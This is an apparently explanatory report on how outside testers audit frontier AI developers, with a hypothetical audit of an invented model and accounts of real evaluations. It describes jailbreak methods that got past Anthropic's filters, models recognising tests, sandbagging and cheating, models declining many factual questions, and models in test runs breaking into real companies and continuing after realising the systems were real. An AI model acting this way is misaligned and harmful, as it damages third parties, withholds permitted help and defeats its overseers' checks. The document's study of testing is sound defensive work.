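| Compute records | Whether the company has trained models it didn't mention | Whether the records are complete |
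| Staff interviews | Whether people follow the written procedures | Whether they feel free to talk |

Compute records are the hardest of these to use. They track how a company uses its computing power, so a large unexplained gap could point to a hidden training run. Brundage and colleagues say that doing this well is technically difficult, and that less demanding audits will probably have to accept the company's figures without checking them.

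The amount of detail matters as much as the type of record. A developer may only confirm that its own results don't contradict the tester's, as OpenAI did for METR's evaluation of GPT-5. Rerunning a test takes far more detail. The Frontier Model Forum says a tester may need a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation, from the exact prompts to the scoring rules, which is often difficult to arrange. Reviewing the test's design on paper takes fewer resources, but the Forum acknowledges that it can't catch mistakes that occur only when the test runs.

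Information about training data can also show testers where to look, for example if a developer reveals how much text on virology got past its data filters. But Charnock and colleagues doubt that one kind of access can replace another. A tester with the complete training data but only black-box access to the model would still struggle to find a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour.

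### What developers worry about

A model's weights are the most valuable thing a developer could lose. In February 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. This leak is more relevant to testing than most thefts because it followed from access that Meta had granted for research. However, Meta had given the researchers copies of the model, which testers rarely need.

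Trade secrets can leak in less obvious ways. Researchers have used output probabilities to work out details of a closed model's size and design. Testers who work for several companies may also carry know-how from one to another. Casper and colleagues argue, however, that employees could be a bigger risk because AI companies constantly hire from each other.

Hurel and colleagues tried to rank kinds of access by risk through workshops at RUSI, a British defence think tank. They rated permission to change a model's internals as the riskiest, and querying the model and seeing test results as among the least risky. The ratings draw on research, reported incidents and the judgment of experts, some from AI companies, and Google supported the project. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and say that some of the threats are hypothetical. Even so, the ranking suggests that security is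 a weak reason for refusing generous black-box access.

Brundage and colleagues mention that privacy law also restricts access to some datasets, and that export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain information. A confidentiality agreement doesn't remove either restriction, so a developer may have to withhold some data or limit which members of a testing team can see it.

### Sharing access without sharing copies

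The simplest protection is to keep the model on the developer's servers. Casper and colleagues describe an interface through which testers could run almost any white-box analysis without being able to download the weights. In a variant, testers develop their methods on a mock model and then submit them to be run on the real one. Designing such an interface is still an open problem, because some combinations of outputs would let a tester reconstruct the weights. Someone would also have to settle disputes about which requests are too revealing.

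Working on site gives testers more freedom with less risk of a leak. They use the developer's machines in a secure room, much as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear plants. Alternatively, the developer can lend them monitored devices. Brundage and colleagues also suggest borrowing the "clean room" from company mergers, where a small team examines confidential material in an isolated space and stays out of any decision where that knowledge would give them a conflict of interest. Hurel and colleagues recommend ordinary security measures as well, including hardware keys and accounts that expire automatically, since an attacker can use a forgotten login.

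These arrangements protect the developer's secrets but not the tester's, because the developer can usually record the questions a tester sends to a model on its servers. A secure enclave could protect both. This is a sealed area of a chip that runs an agreed program on data that even the machine's owner can't read. The developer puts in the model, the tester puts in the questions, and only the agreed results come out.

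In 2024 OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software, tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes how they used enclaves on Nvidia H100 chips to run part of a public biology dataset, hosted by the institute, against GPT-2, an open model from 2019 that stood in for Anthropic's own. The trial showed that two organisations could run the procedure together, but neither risked exposing a real secret. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports a later test involving a company's private model.

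Scale may be the main obstacle to using enclaves. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which presents another enclave prototype, pointed out that enclaves on chips like the H100 couldn't yet span several chips, while the largest models need many. Charnock and colleagues add that all parties must be online at the same time. For now, on-site work and controlled interfaces seem more practical ways to give deep access to a frontier model.

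### AEF-1 and the terms of a test

Good access is of limited use if the developer can rush the tester, choose the questions or suppress the report. In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for independent tests. It requires enough technical access to assess the test's subject. It also recommends that testers receive relevant information such as system prompts, earlier internal results and known vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues note that AEF-1 doesn't specify when each kind of access is necessary. A tester can adopt the standard without the developer's involvement, but still needs the developer to agree to the access.

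SecureBio, which helped write the standard, has published an account of how it applies it. It chooses its own methods, controls the analysis, and discloses who funded the work. The developer sees the report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but cannot remove unfavourable results. SecureBio states whether any cuts affect its conclusions, and whether it had enough access to reach them. Reporting on access gives a tester some leverage, because a developer that provides too little risks a public complaint. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors count an unjustified refusal of access against the company.

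SecureBio also guards its test questions, because a developer that knows them could train a model to handle those cases well without fixing the underlying problem. It forbids developers from training on its tests, withholds the scoring information, and reports only overall results, which don't show which questions a model got right. It also keeps one set of questions entirely private. If a model behaves very differently on that set than on the other questions, something has probably gone wrong with the others.

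The largest gap between what testers need and what they get is in time. The EU code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests, while outside testers of two Anthropic models in 2025 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues say that with three weeks or less, testers usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones, so they tend to find only obvious problems. GPT-4 was tested for six months before release, and in 2023 Anderljung and colleagues wanted at least that long for every frontier model. Few developers would accept such a delay now, and long tests have a drawback, because the developer may change the model before release. Starting early and briefly retesting the final version would reduce that problem. Access to output probabilities can also save some time, because testers then need fewer queries to get precise results.

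### Legal protection for good-faith testing

Testing safeguards means trying to break them, which can look like an attack. A safe harbor is a rule that protects people from legal action or retaliation if they meet certain conditions. Anderljung and colleagues called for safe harbors for AI testers in 2023. They argued that people who fear punishment for honest mistakes will stick to checklists and avoid the exploratory work that uncovers unknown dangers.

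An invited tester can get some of this protection by contract. Hurel and colleagues suggest waiving liability for good-faith research and requiring testers to tell the developer about any dangerous ability within a fixed number of hours. An uninvited researcher who works on the public product has no such contract, and the developer's terms of use may forbid what the research requires. These researchers depend on a public promise from the developer not to sue them or close their accounts.

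A developer can only waive its own legal claims, though. It can't stop a prosecutor from applying a computer-crime law, so full protection would need legislation. Brundage and colleagues want governments and developers to create safe harbors, but only for testers who follow established good practice, and without leaving a gap in liability. If a careless tester let a working attack leak, the people it harmed would still need someone to hold responsible.

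## How an outside test runs, from scope to verdict

The developer described earlier says its new model can't break into a well-defended network and that its filters block requests for help. Suppose it calls the model Heron, plans to release it on March 1, and brings in an outside tester in early January to check both claims. Heron is invented, but the tester's steps follow the audit workflow that Brundage and colleagues recommend, and METR took several of these steps at Anthropic in 2026.

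### Agreeing what would disprove the claims

The tester and the developer first sign a contract that sets out the scope and aims of the work and who is responsible for what. The scope might be cyberattacks with Heron, which leaves out biological weapons and the developer's other models. Brundage and colleagues want the final report to list such exclusions and the reason for each, such as a lack of money or denied access.

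Words like "well-defended" and "break into" are too vague to test. The two sides might instead agree on 60 attempts against a simulated company network with up-to-date security software, with $1,000 of computing power per attempt. The claim might count as false if Heron takes over the main server even once. These details can decide the result. If Heron fails in all 20 attempts of a shorter test, its true success rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. After 60 failures, that limit falls to 5 percent. A smaller computing budget would make a break-in less likely during the test without making Heron any safer.

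Brundage and colleagues recommend pre-registration, a practice from the sciences in which the tester writes down the questions, measures and pass marks before seeing any results, so that neither side can change them later. They also want testers to be free to choose their own methods and widen the scope when something unexpected turns up, because a company can technically meet a narrow commitment while leaving the real risk unexamined. The tester can do both by keeping the planned tests fixed and labelling anything added later as exploratory.

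There is no accepted set of criteria for frontier models yet, so a tester may have to use the developer's own, which can be hard to apply. For example, one threshold in Anthropic's July 2026 policy concerns AI dramatically speeding up the company's progress. Anthropic meets it if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

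METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which includes the threshold. Anthropic had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, thinks it already has. The word "plausible" favours Cotra's reading, but anyone writing such a rule should decide in advance how much certainty it requires.

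### A cheap screen before the expert test

Testing every model thoroughly for every danger would take more experts than anyone has. In its 2024 post, Anthropic proposed testing in two stages. Developers would first run a very fast automated test that covers many kinds of danger. If it flagged a possible problem, a more thorough test would follow, probably with human experts trying to get the model to show the suspected ability. Anthropic wanted the automated test to err towards false alarms rather than misses.

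This is because a false alarm leads to one unnecessary expert test, but after a miss nobody looks again. Suppose developers run 1,000 screens a year, each checking one model for one kind of danger, and 20 of these cases are really dangerous. The table compares two screening methods, using invented numbers.

| | Less sensitive screen | More sensitive screen |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cases flagged | 15 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
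| Harmless cases flagged | 10 of 980 | 98 of 980 |
| Expert tests needed | 25 | 117 |
| Dangerous cases missed | 5 | 1 |

The more sensitive screen leads to 92 extra expert tests and catches 4 more dangerous cases. At $50,000 each, the extra tests cost $4.6 million, or $1.15 million for each additional dangerous case caught. This is cheap if a missed case could cause damage on the scale of the hundreds of billions of dollars that Anthropic counts as a catastrophe.

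An expert test is worth its cost c when p × L exceeds c, where p is the chance that the case is dangerous and L is the expected loss if nobody catches the danger. If the test costs $50,000 and the expected loss is $1 billion, p only has to exceed 1 in 20,000. If the experts would catch only half of the real dangers, p has to exceed 1 in 10,000.

Most flags from a sensitive screen are false. In the example, 98 of the 117 flagged cases are harmless, so staff may start to dismiss flags. The screen also stops being useful once every new model sets it off, as had nearly happened with Anthropic's quick biology tests by February 2026. Every case then goes to the experts, whose time becomes the bottleneck. Under Anthropic's proposal, developers would run the screen themselves, so an outsider would still have to check that they ran it properly and on the right model.

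### Running the tests and checking the developer's

Heron solves several old hacking exercises in the screening test, so the experts take over. The developer gives them one version with safeguards and one without. They run the 60 planned attempts on the version without safeguards, then spend several days working with it directly, changing its tools and instructions wherever it gets stuck. They also attack the filters on the protected version. Brundage and colleagues value standard procedures for making results comparable between companies, but they consider loosely structured attempts to make a system fail essential for finding problems nobody anticipated.

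The exercises have to measure hacking skill, so Heron shouldn't be able to solve them by recalling published solutions. If nobody defends the simulated network, success is weaker evidence that Heron could break into networks where security staff would notice an intruder. The testers also read the records of failed attempts, because a crashed program and a lack of ability can produce the same score.

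Next, the testers check the developer's own work. Suppose the developer reported that Heron solved 2 of 40 network exercises. The testers rerun 10 of them, and Heron solves 3, more than the developer reported for all 40. They find that a 30-minute time limit in the developer's setup caused the lower score. Rerunning a sample can also expose a developer that published only its favourable results.

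Sometimes a developer's case rests on an argument or a survey, so an outside tester has nothing to rerun. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined such a case in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic gave METR a draft of its internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. In May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used a model, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

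### Corrections, redactions and the verdict

The testers send the developer a draft. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have set opportunities to correct facts, add missing evidence and respond to preliminary conclusions. The testers record the objections so readers can see how they dealt with each one. If the two sides can't resolve a dispute, it goes to something like arbitration.

In Heron's case, the developer points out that one of three successful break-ins used a password that the testers had accidentally left in the exercise files. The testers confirm this and discard the attempt. The developer also asks them to replace "can sometimes break in" with "has emerging skills". They refuse, because the new wording would change the conclusion without correcting a fact.

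Redacting confidential information is harder to separate from influencing the result. Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the October assessment. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

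Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could also give other companies a roadmap for going faster. The second reason is serious, since METR was worried about faster progress. But Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR's best guess was that about 80 percent of the speed-up came from AI, and that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the number. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgment on the central question. Brundage and colleagues would give unredacted reports to a company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, which would let at least a few people check the reasoning.

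They want the published version to state the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions with any reservations, and the reasoning. For Heron, it might say that the unprotected model took over the simulated network in 2 of 60 attempts, so the claim about its ability is false. It might add that eight weeks of attacks on the filters produced no serious help with a break-in, so the testers found no reason to doubt the claim about the filters.

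A verdict with several parts is more informative than a single pass or fail, because a model can pose low risk now and still trigger a rule that its developer set for itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models it had on July 15 were low. But METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

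### Four levels of assurance

The report on Heron would also give one of the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose.

| Level and duration | Evidence | Can reveal | Can miss | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited: weeks to a few months | Black-box tests, some documents, company statements | Abilities that standard tests bring out; obvious failures of safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out; hidden systems; gaps between documents and practice | Three weeks of testing found no evidence of reliable help with new kinds of cyberattack |
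| AAL-2, moderate: months at least | Gray-box tests, samples of logs, decision records, interviews across the company | Carelessness; selective reporting of results; broken procedures in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training; sophisticated fraud | The auditors reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure |
| AAL-3, high: several years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware supplies | Computing records rule out undisclosed training above an agreed size |
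| AAL-4, very high: continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade checks; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Hardware checks and logs confirm compliance even if the company tried to evade them |

The levels measure confidence in the auditor's conclusions, not safety, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. At AAL-1 the auditor mostly takes the company's word. At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, but assumes that the sampled areas are typical and that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. The biggest change comes at AAL-3, where the auditor starts to look seriously for deception. Even AAL-3 would not satisfy someone who believed that the company would cheat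 whenever it could. For that situation, Brundage and colleagues borrow from arms control and suggest that countries such as the United States and China might need AAL-4 to verify an agreement on AI safety.

According to the January 2026 paper, AAL-1 was achievable immediately and AAL-2 should be ready by early to mid-2026, given investment in standard methods and in protecting trade secrets. AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon, but the paper called both dates uncertain.

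By December 2026, the timeline for AAL-2 had been only partly met. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic came close to that level on one question, how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes scores for unreleased models, data on training compute, internal surveys and documents, and about 15 interviews with key staff. But the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld some relevant information. An AAL-2 audit would also cover safeguards and release decisions, and check that the models examined were the ones in use. METR's assessment is good evidence that a developer can provide access of this depth, but not that full AAL-2 audits are routine.

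The AAL-3 date now looks optimistic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was giving six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers. This is a step towards the lasting presence that AAL-3 requires. But company policy still determines how much access METR and similar groups get. An AAL-3 auditor would have the authority to examine any system, process or decision, which better technology alone won't provide. AAL-4 by late 2027 seems even less likely, because it needs all of this as well as ways to verify hardware.

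### How a true finding can mislead

Even if the testers' findings are all correct, a reader could draw the wrong conclusion about the company by treating the part they examined as representative of the whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

The company may have other, riskier models. While the testers examine Heron, the company's staff might be using a stronger successor with no filters. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how much this can matter in practice. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the gains that METR described came from three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at the public models could argue that Anthropic had made one jump and then continued at its old pace. The internal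 models made that argument untenable. A tester limited to public products could therefore have misjudged the company's pace even if every score was accurate.

The configuration may also change. On March 20, Heron's developer lets the model run code on users' computers. The weights are the same, but the testers' findings now apply to a version no longer in use. Changes to the system prompt, the filter settings or the rules that route questions between models can have the same effect. The mismatch can exist from the start if the developer gives the testers a trial version with stricter settings than customers will get.

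Parts that are safe separately can be dangerous in combination. Heron may refuse to plan an attack in one conversation, yet provide the plan piece by piece when asked five innocent-looking questions in separate conversations. Software that lets the model take many steps and use other programs can create similar problems. Testing the parts separately can also overstate the risk, because good controls can keep the risk low even when a model has worrying abilities. Testers therefore need to examine the whole product under realistic conditions.

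Finally, a company may protect its product well but keep the weights on a poorly guarded training system, where a thief could copy them. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have already stolen research secrets from at least two frontier companies.

Because of these errors, they want auditors to examine the whole company, though they admit that this is hard in practice and that auditors easily drift towards whatever is simplest to examine. Learning who wrote a document, and under what pressure, also helps an auditor decide how far to trust it. Testers with only a few weeks can at least word their findings narrowly. For Heron, they could name the version and settings they tested and say that they did not examine internal models or security.

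### When the measurements fall short

Heron's testers might also misjudge the model itself. One common reason is weak elicitation, which makes a model look less capable than it is. The testers planned to spend $1,000 on each attempt, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put the median researcher's daily use of AI agents at $2,400 in October, at list prices, and use at the 90th percentile at $23,000. So a serious attacker, or the developer's own staff, might get Heron to do much more than the testers did. The testers can check for this by repeating the test with several budgets. If the success rate is still rising at the largest budget, they haven't found the limit of Heron's ability.

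Test scores can also make a model look more capable than it is at ordinary work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Yet OpenAI estimated that its agents completed without help only 46 percent of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks.

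The two figures come from different models and tasks, but the type of work probably explains much of the gap. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The checkable tasks are more relevant to Heron, since an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked.

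A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Suppose Heron would exceed its instructions in 10 percent of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90 percent of tests, the testers will see this behaviour in only 1 percent of them. The rate they see is b × (1 − r), where b is the true rate and r is the share of tests that the model recognises. If the model recognises every test, they will never see the behaviour, however many tests they run. They could correct for r if they knew it, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning this in its written reasoning. PulseAugur's *METR finds Anthropic's Claude Opus sabotage risk low but urges deeper analysis*, a machine-written summary, reports that METR raised this problem when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. More realistic exercises should lower r, and methods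 that examine a model's internals may help too.

A related problem is that a model may underperform on purpose. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the review helped it conclude that this was unlikely. The review also found many cases of cheating, which can raise scores. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that the results were not misleading, though that evidence depended on OpenAI's word.

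Automated scoring adds another risk. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz warns that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is a commentator's impression, not a controlled experiment, but it is a good reason for people to check a sample of the scores.

Even when a model tries its best, the tests may be too easy to measure what it can do. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but the newest models still failed relatively few tasks in the whole set. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) described the expanded set as "nearly saturated". As a result, METR's time-horizon estimates became very imprecise. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) reported that METR's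 estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours.

Harder tests are expensive because people must first attempt the tasks to establish how long they take. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that getting two people to complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and could easily cost over $1 million. If AI models' time horizons double about every four months, the next set of tests needs tasks twice as long and costs about twice as much to calibrate.

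*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found another weakness by reanalysing METR's data to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons of individual models by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend across many models is solid, but the uncertainty about individual models is awkward for scaling policies because a safety threshold usually applies to one model.

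Testers can confidently say a model lacks an ability only if it fails a good test of that ability. Once Heron passes every network exercise, the developer has to argue instead that its safeguards will hold. For other questions, testers can use evidence from inside the company, as METR did at Anthropic with interviews and internal data. Deeper access therefore matters more as models improve, because they start passing the tests that need only black-box access.

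Publishing a test can shorten its useful life. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had published descriptions of many of its tasks, so a developer could create training data for similar ones or pay a contractor to do it. Keeping questions private, as SecureBio does, makes this harder. Testers can also put distinctive text in a test to help them detect later whether a model was trained on it. But outsiders can't judge the quality of questions they can't see, and secrecy doesn't help when a model recognises that it is being tested or is too capable for the test to measure.

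### Verdicts that expire

A verdict can be out of date by the time it appears. METR published its view of Anthropic's July 15 models on November 5, almost four months later, and by then two newer models had finished training. METR's separate assessment of October reduced that gap. Exact dates also help readers, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the assessment covered February 16 to March 16.

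Brundage and colleagues want certificates to lapse when the conditions behind them change. They would match the timing of checks to how fast each part of a company changes. Auditors might examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and review training runs, releases and serious incidents as they happen. Software would monitor the product's behaviour and settings continuously. Information security and aviation already have rules of this kind, but companies update AI systems much more often than most regulated products.

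Heron's certificate would list the version of the model, its filters, its system prompt and its tools. On March 20, the developer adds the ability to run code, so the finding about the filters is suspended until the testers have attacked the new version. They don't need to repeat all eight weeks of work, because they can start with the attacks that running code makes easier.

Nobody has agreed on how large a change should trigger a retest. If the threshold is too low, the testers will never finish, and the developer may put off useful security fixes to avoid another review. If it is too high, small changes can add up. Suppose the rule requires a retest only when an update raises the success rate of attacks by more than 5 percent of its previous level. Ten updates of 3 percent each would raise the rate by about a third without triggering a retest. Heron's testers should therefore compare each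 new version with the one they originally tested, not just with the one before it.

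## What outside testers have done so far

### What developers have promised on paper

Few developers have made firm written promises to let outsiders audit them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve published scaling policies on 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A policy gets 0 percent on a criterion if it never mentions the subject, 50 for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100 for the highest possible standard. Firm wording ("we will") scores higher than tentative wording ("we may consider"). For each criterion, one researcher assigned the initial scores and two others reviewed them.

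These are the main results for external audit:

| Developer | Score | What its policy promises |
|---|---|---|
| G42 (Abu Dhabi) | 90% | Annual external audits of compliance, plus outside advice on its assessments |
| Anthropic | 75% | A third-party compliance review about once a year, limited to procedure |
| OpenAI | 50% | Outside checks of security controls and outside stress tests of safeguards, but no audit of whether it follows its policy |
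| Cohere | 25% | Outside attempts to break into its systems and misuse its models |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI | 10% each | Mentions of outside expertise, with no commitment to an audit |

The scores measure what a policy promises and in how much detail, so G42's score doesn't mean that outsiders have examined G42 more closely than they have examined Anthropic. A company could earn a high score and then hire weak auditors or break its promises. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI committed to sharing test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, where developers usually report them. They did the work at SaferAI, a research group that also helped write G42's policy. They disclose this and publish their reasoning for every score, so readers can check whether they scored G42 too generously.

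All twelve policies scored 0 percent on another criterion, a promise to let outside testers write their reports independently and without suppression. A developer could therefore hire an auditor each year and suppress a bad report without breaking its policy.

### Anthropic's rules on external review

Anthropic's scores are for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025. The rewritten policy has a section on external review that says much more about publication than that version did. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must get an external review if a risk report covers a model that it judges to have crossed its threshold for automated AI research, and if the public version of the report omits too much for readers to meaningfully assess the conclusions. As of October 2026, Anthropic had not declared that threshold met, so the rule had presumably not required any of METR's reviews.

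Version 3.2, which Anthropic adopted on April 29, 2026, allows the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request a review in other cases too, and requires the Trust's approval of the company's choice of reviewers. The Trust is part of Anthropic's own governance, so outsiders still don't control the choice, but the executives who approved a risk report can no longer choose its reviewers alone.

The policy requires reviewers to understand how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the review and their managers can't have close personal relationships with anyone there. The policy also rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies.

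A reviewer receives the risk report with only the redactions that the law requires or that protect Anthropic's legal rights. Since July, the company has been able to divide a report among several reviewers, as long as at least one reads each part. This makes it easier to match sections to experts, but it could mean that nobody outside the company judges the argument as a whole.

Anthropic asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days. Reviewers assess the reasoning, say where they disagree, recommend ways to reduce risk, and judge whether the redactions in the public version are justified. They can't reveal confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. This is close to the promise that Stelling and colleagues found in none of the policies.

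Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve a risk report before it goes to the board and the Trust, and the reviewer may receive it up to a week after that. The reviewer's public comments can therefore arrive more than a month after the decision they concern. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust see the report, and may require this later. The policy entitles the reviewer only to the report, not to the models or the underlying data, though Anthropic expects to spend some time answering questions.

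### Reviews of developers' own risk work

In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic had concluded that the model did not cross the threshold for automated research in the company's scaling policy, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgment than it wanted. METR reviewed the report, agreed that the risk was low, and asked for deeper analysis. The model was already on sale when Anthropic published the report, so the review could do more to improve later reports than to inform that release.

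OpenAI got outside advice earlier when it prepared gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights it published in August 2025. Nobody can take back published weights, and anyone can train the safeguards out of them. OpenAI therefore trained the larger model to be as dangerous as it could in biology and hacking, then measured the result. METR, SecureBio and an academic reviewed the method. They saw a draft paper and unpublished details of the training data, and had an hour to question the researchers.

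According to OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent. For example, OpenAI added a test of laboratory troubleshooting that the model could not have seen in training and replaced an outdated virology test. The review could therefore affect the evidence behind the release. But the reviewers were checking a written description of the method, and OpenAI decided which advice to take.

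OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's public models that summer, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to help with simulated misuse, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as Claude or better in most of the tests. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more but made more mistakes.

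A rival developer has the skills to test a model and little reason to be lenient, but it also has a commercial interest in the result. A developer is also unlikely to show a competitor its internal records or unreleased models. These tests covered only models already on the market, so they could not affect the decision to release them.

After a separate three-week examination, METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reported gaps in how OpenAI watched its internal AI agents.

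### Flaws in Anthropic's filters

The clearest case of outsiders finding faults that a developer then fixed involves Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes about a year of work in which both government bodies tested the filters Anthropic uses to block jailbreaks. They began before the launches of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and continued afterwards.

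Anthropic gave the testers early versions of the filters and a range of models, from fully protected to unprotected, so they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against increasingly strong defences. They also received documents on the filters' design, a record of known weaknesses and detailed lists of what the filters were supposed to block.

Direct access to the filters' scores was probably among the most useful things testers had. Like output probabilities, the scores let testers see whether rewording a blocked request had brought it closer to getting through.

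The testers found several kinds of flaw:

- Adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the content could get a request past the filters entirely. Anthropic patched this.
- A universal jailbreak, one that works for many different requests, encoded the conversation so that the filters missed it. Anthropic redesigned the filter system to deal with the whole class of attack instead of blocking the single example.
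- Ciphers and swapped characters also disguised harmful requests. Anthropic improved its detection of them.
- Testers split harmful text into fragments that looked innocent within a longer passage. Anthropic made targeted changes to its filters.
- An automated system turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic was still using this result to improve its safeguards when it published the account in September 2025.

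Anthropic's account is good evidence that outsiders can find serious problems in a developer's defences, since the company had no reason to invent failures of its own filters. It is weaker evidence about how well the fixes worked, because Anthropic chose what to include. The company doesn't say how many flaws the testers found or how long each one remained unfixed. The testers found some of them only after deployment, so real users could have exploited them. Anthropic also doesn't mention delaying any launch because of the findings.

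### Tests that reached real systems

Testing itself caused harm in the summer of 2026. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own past test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found that in six of them, models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

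All six runs took place in environments belonging to Irregular, a company that tests models for hacking ability. Claude's task was to break into a fictional network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told Claude there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left it open, and neither noticed. The models ran without the filters and monitoring that protect the public versions.

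In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target, but found a real company whose website shared the target's name. It took login details and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In each run it eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen login details to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early on, the model had reasoned that uploading the package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then decided that it must be in a simulation, partly because the year on the systems was 2026.

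In the remaining run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

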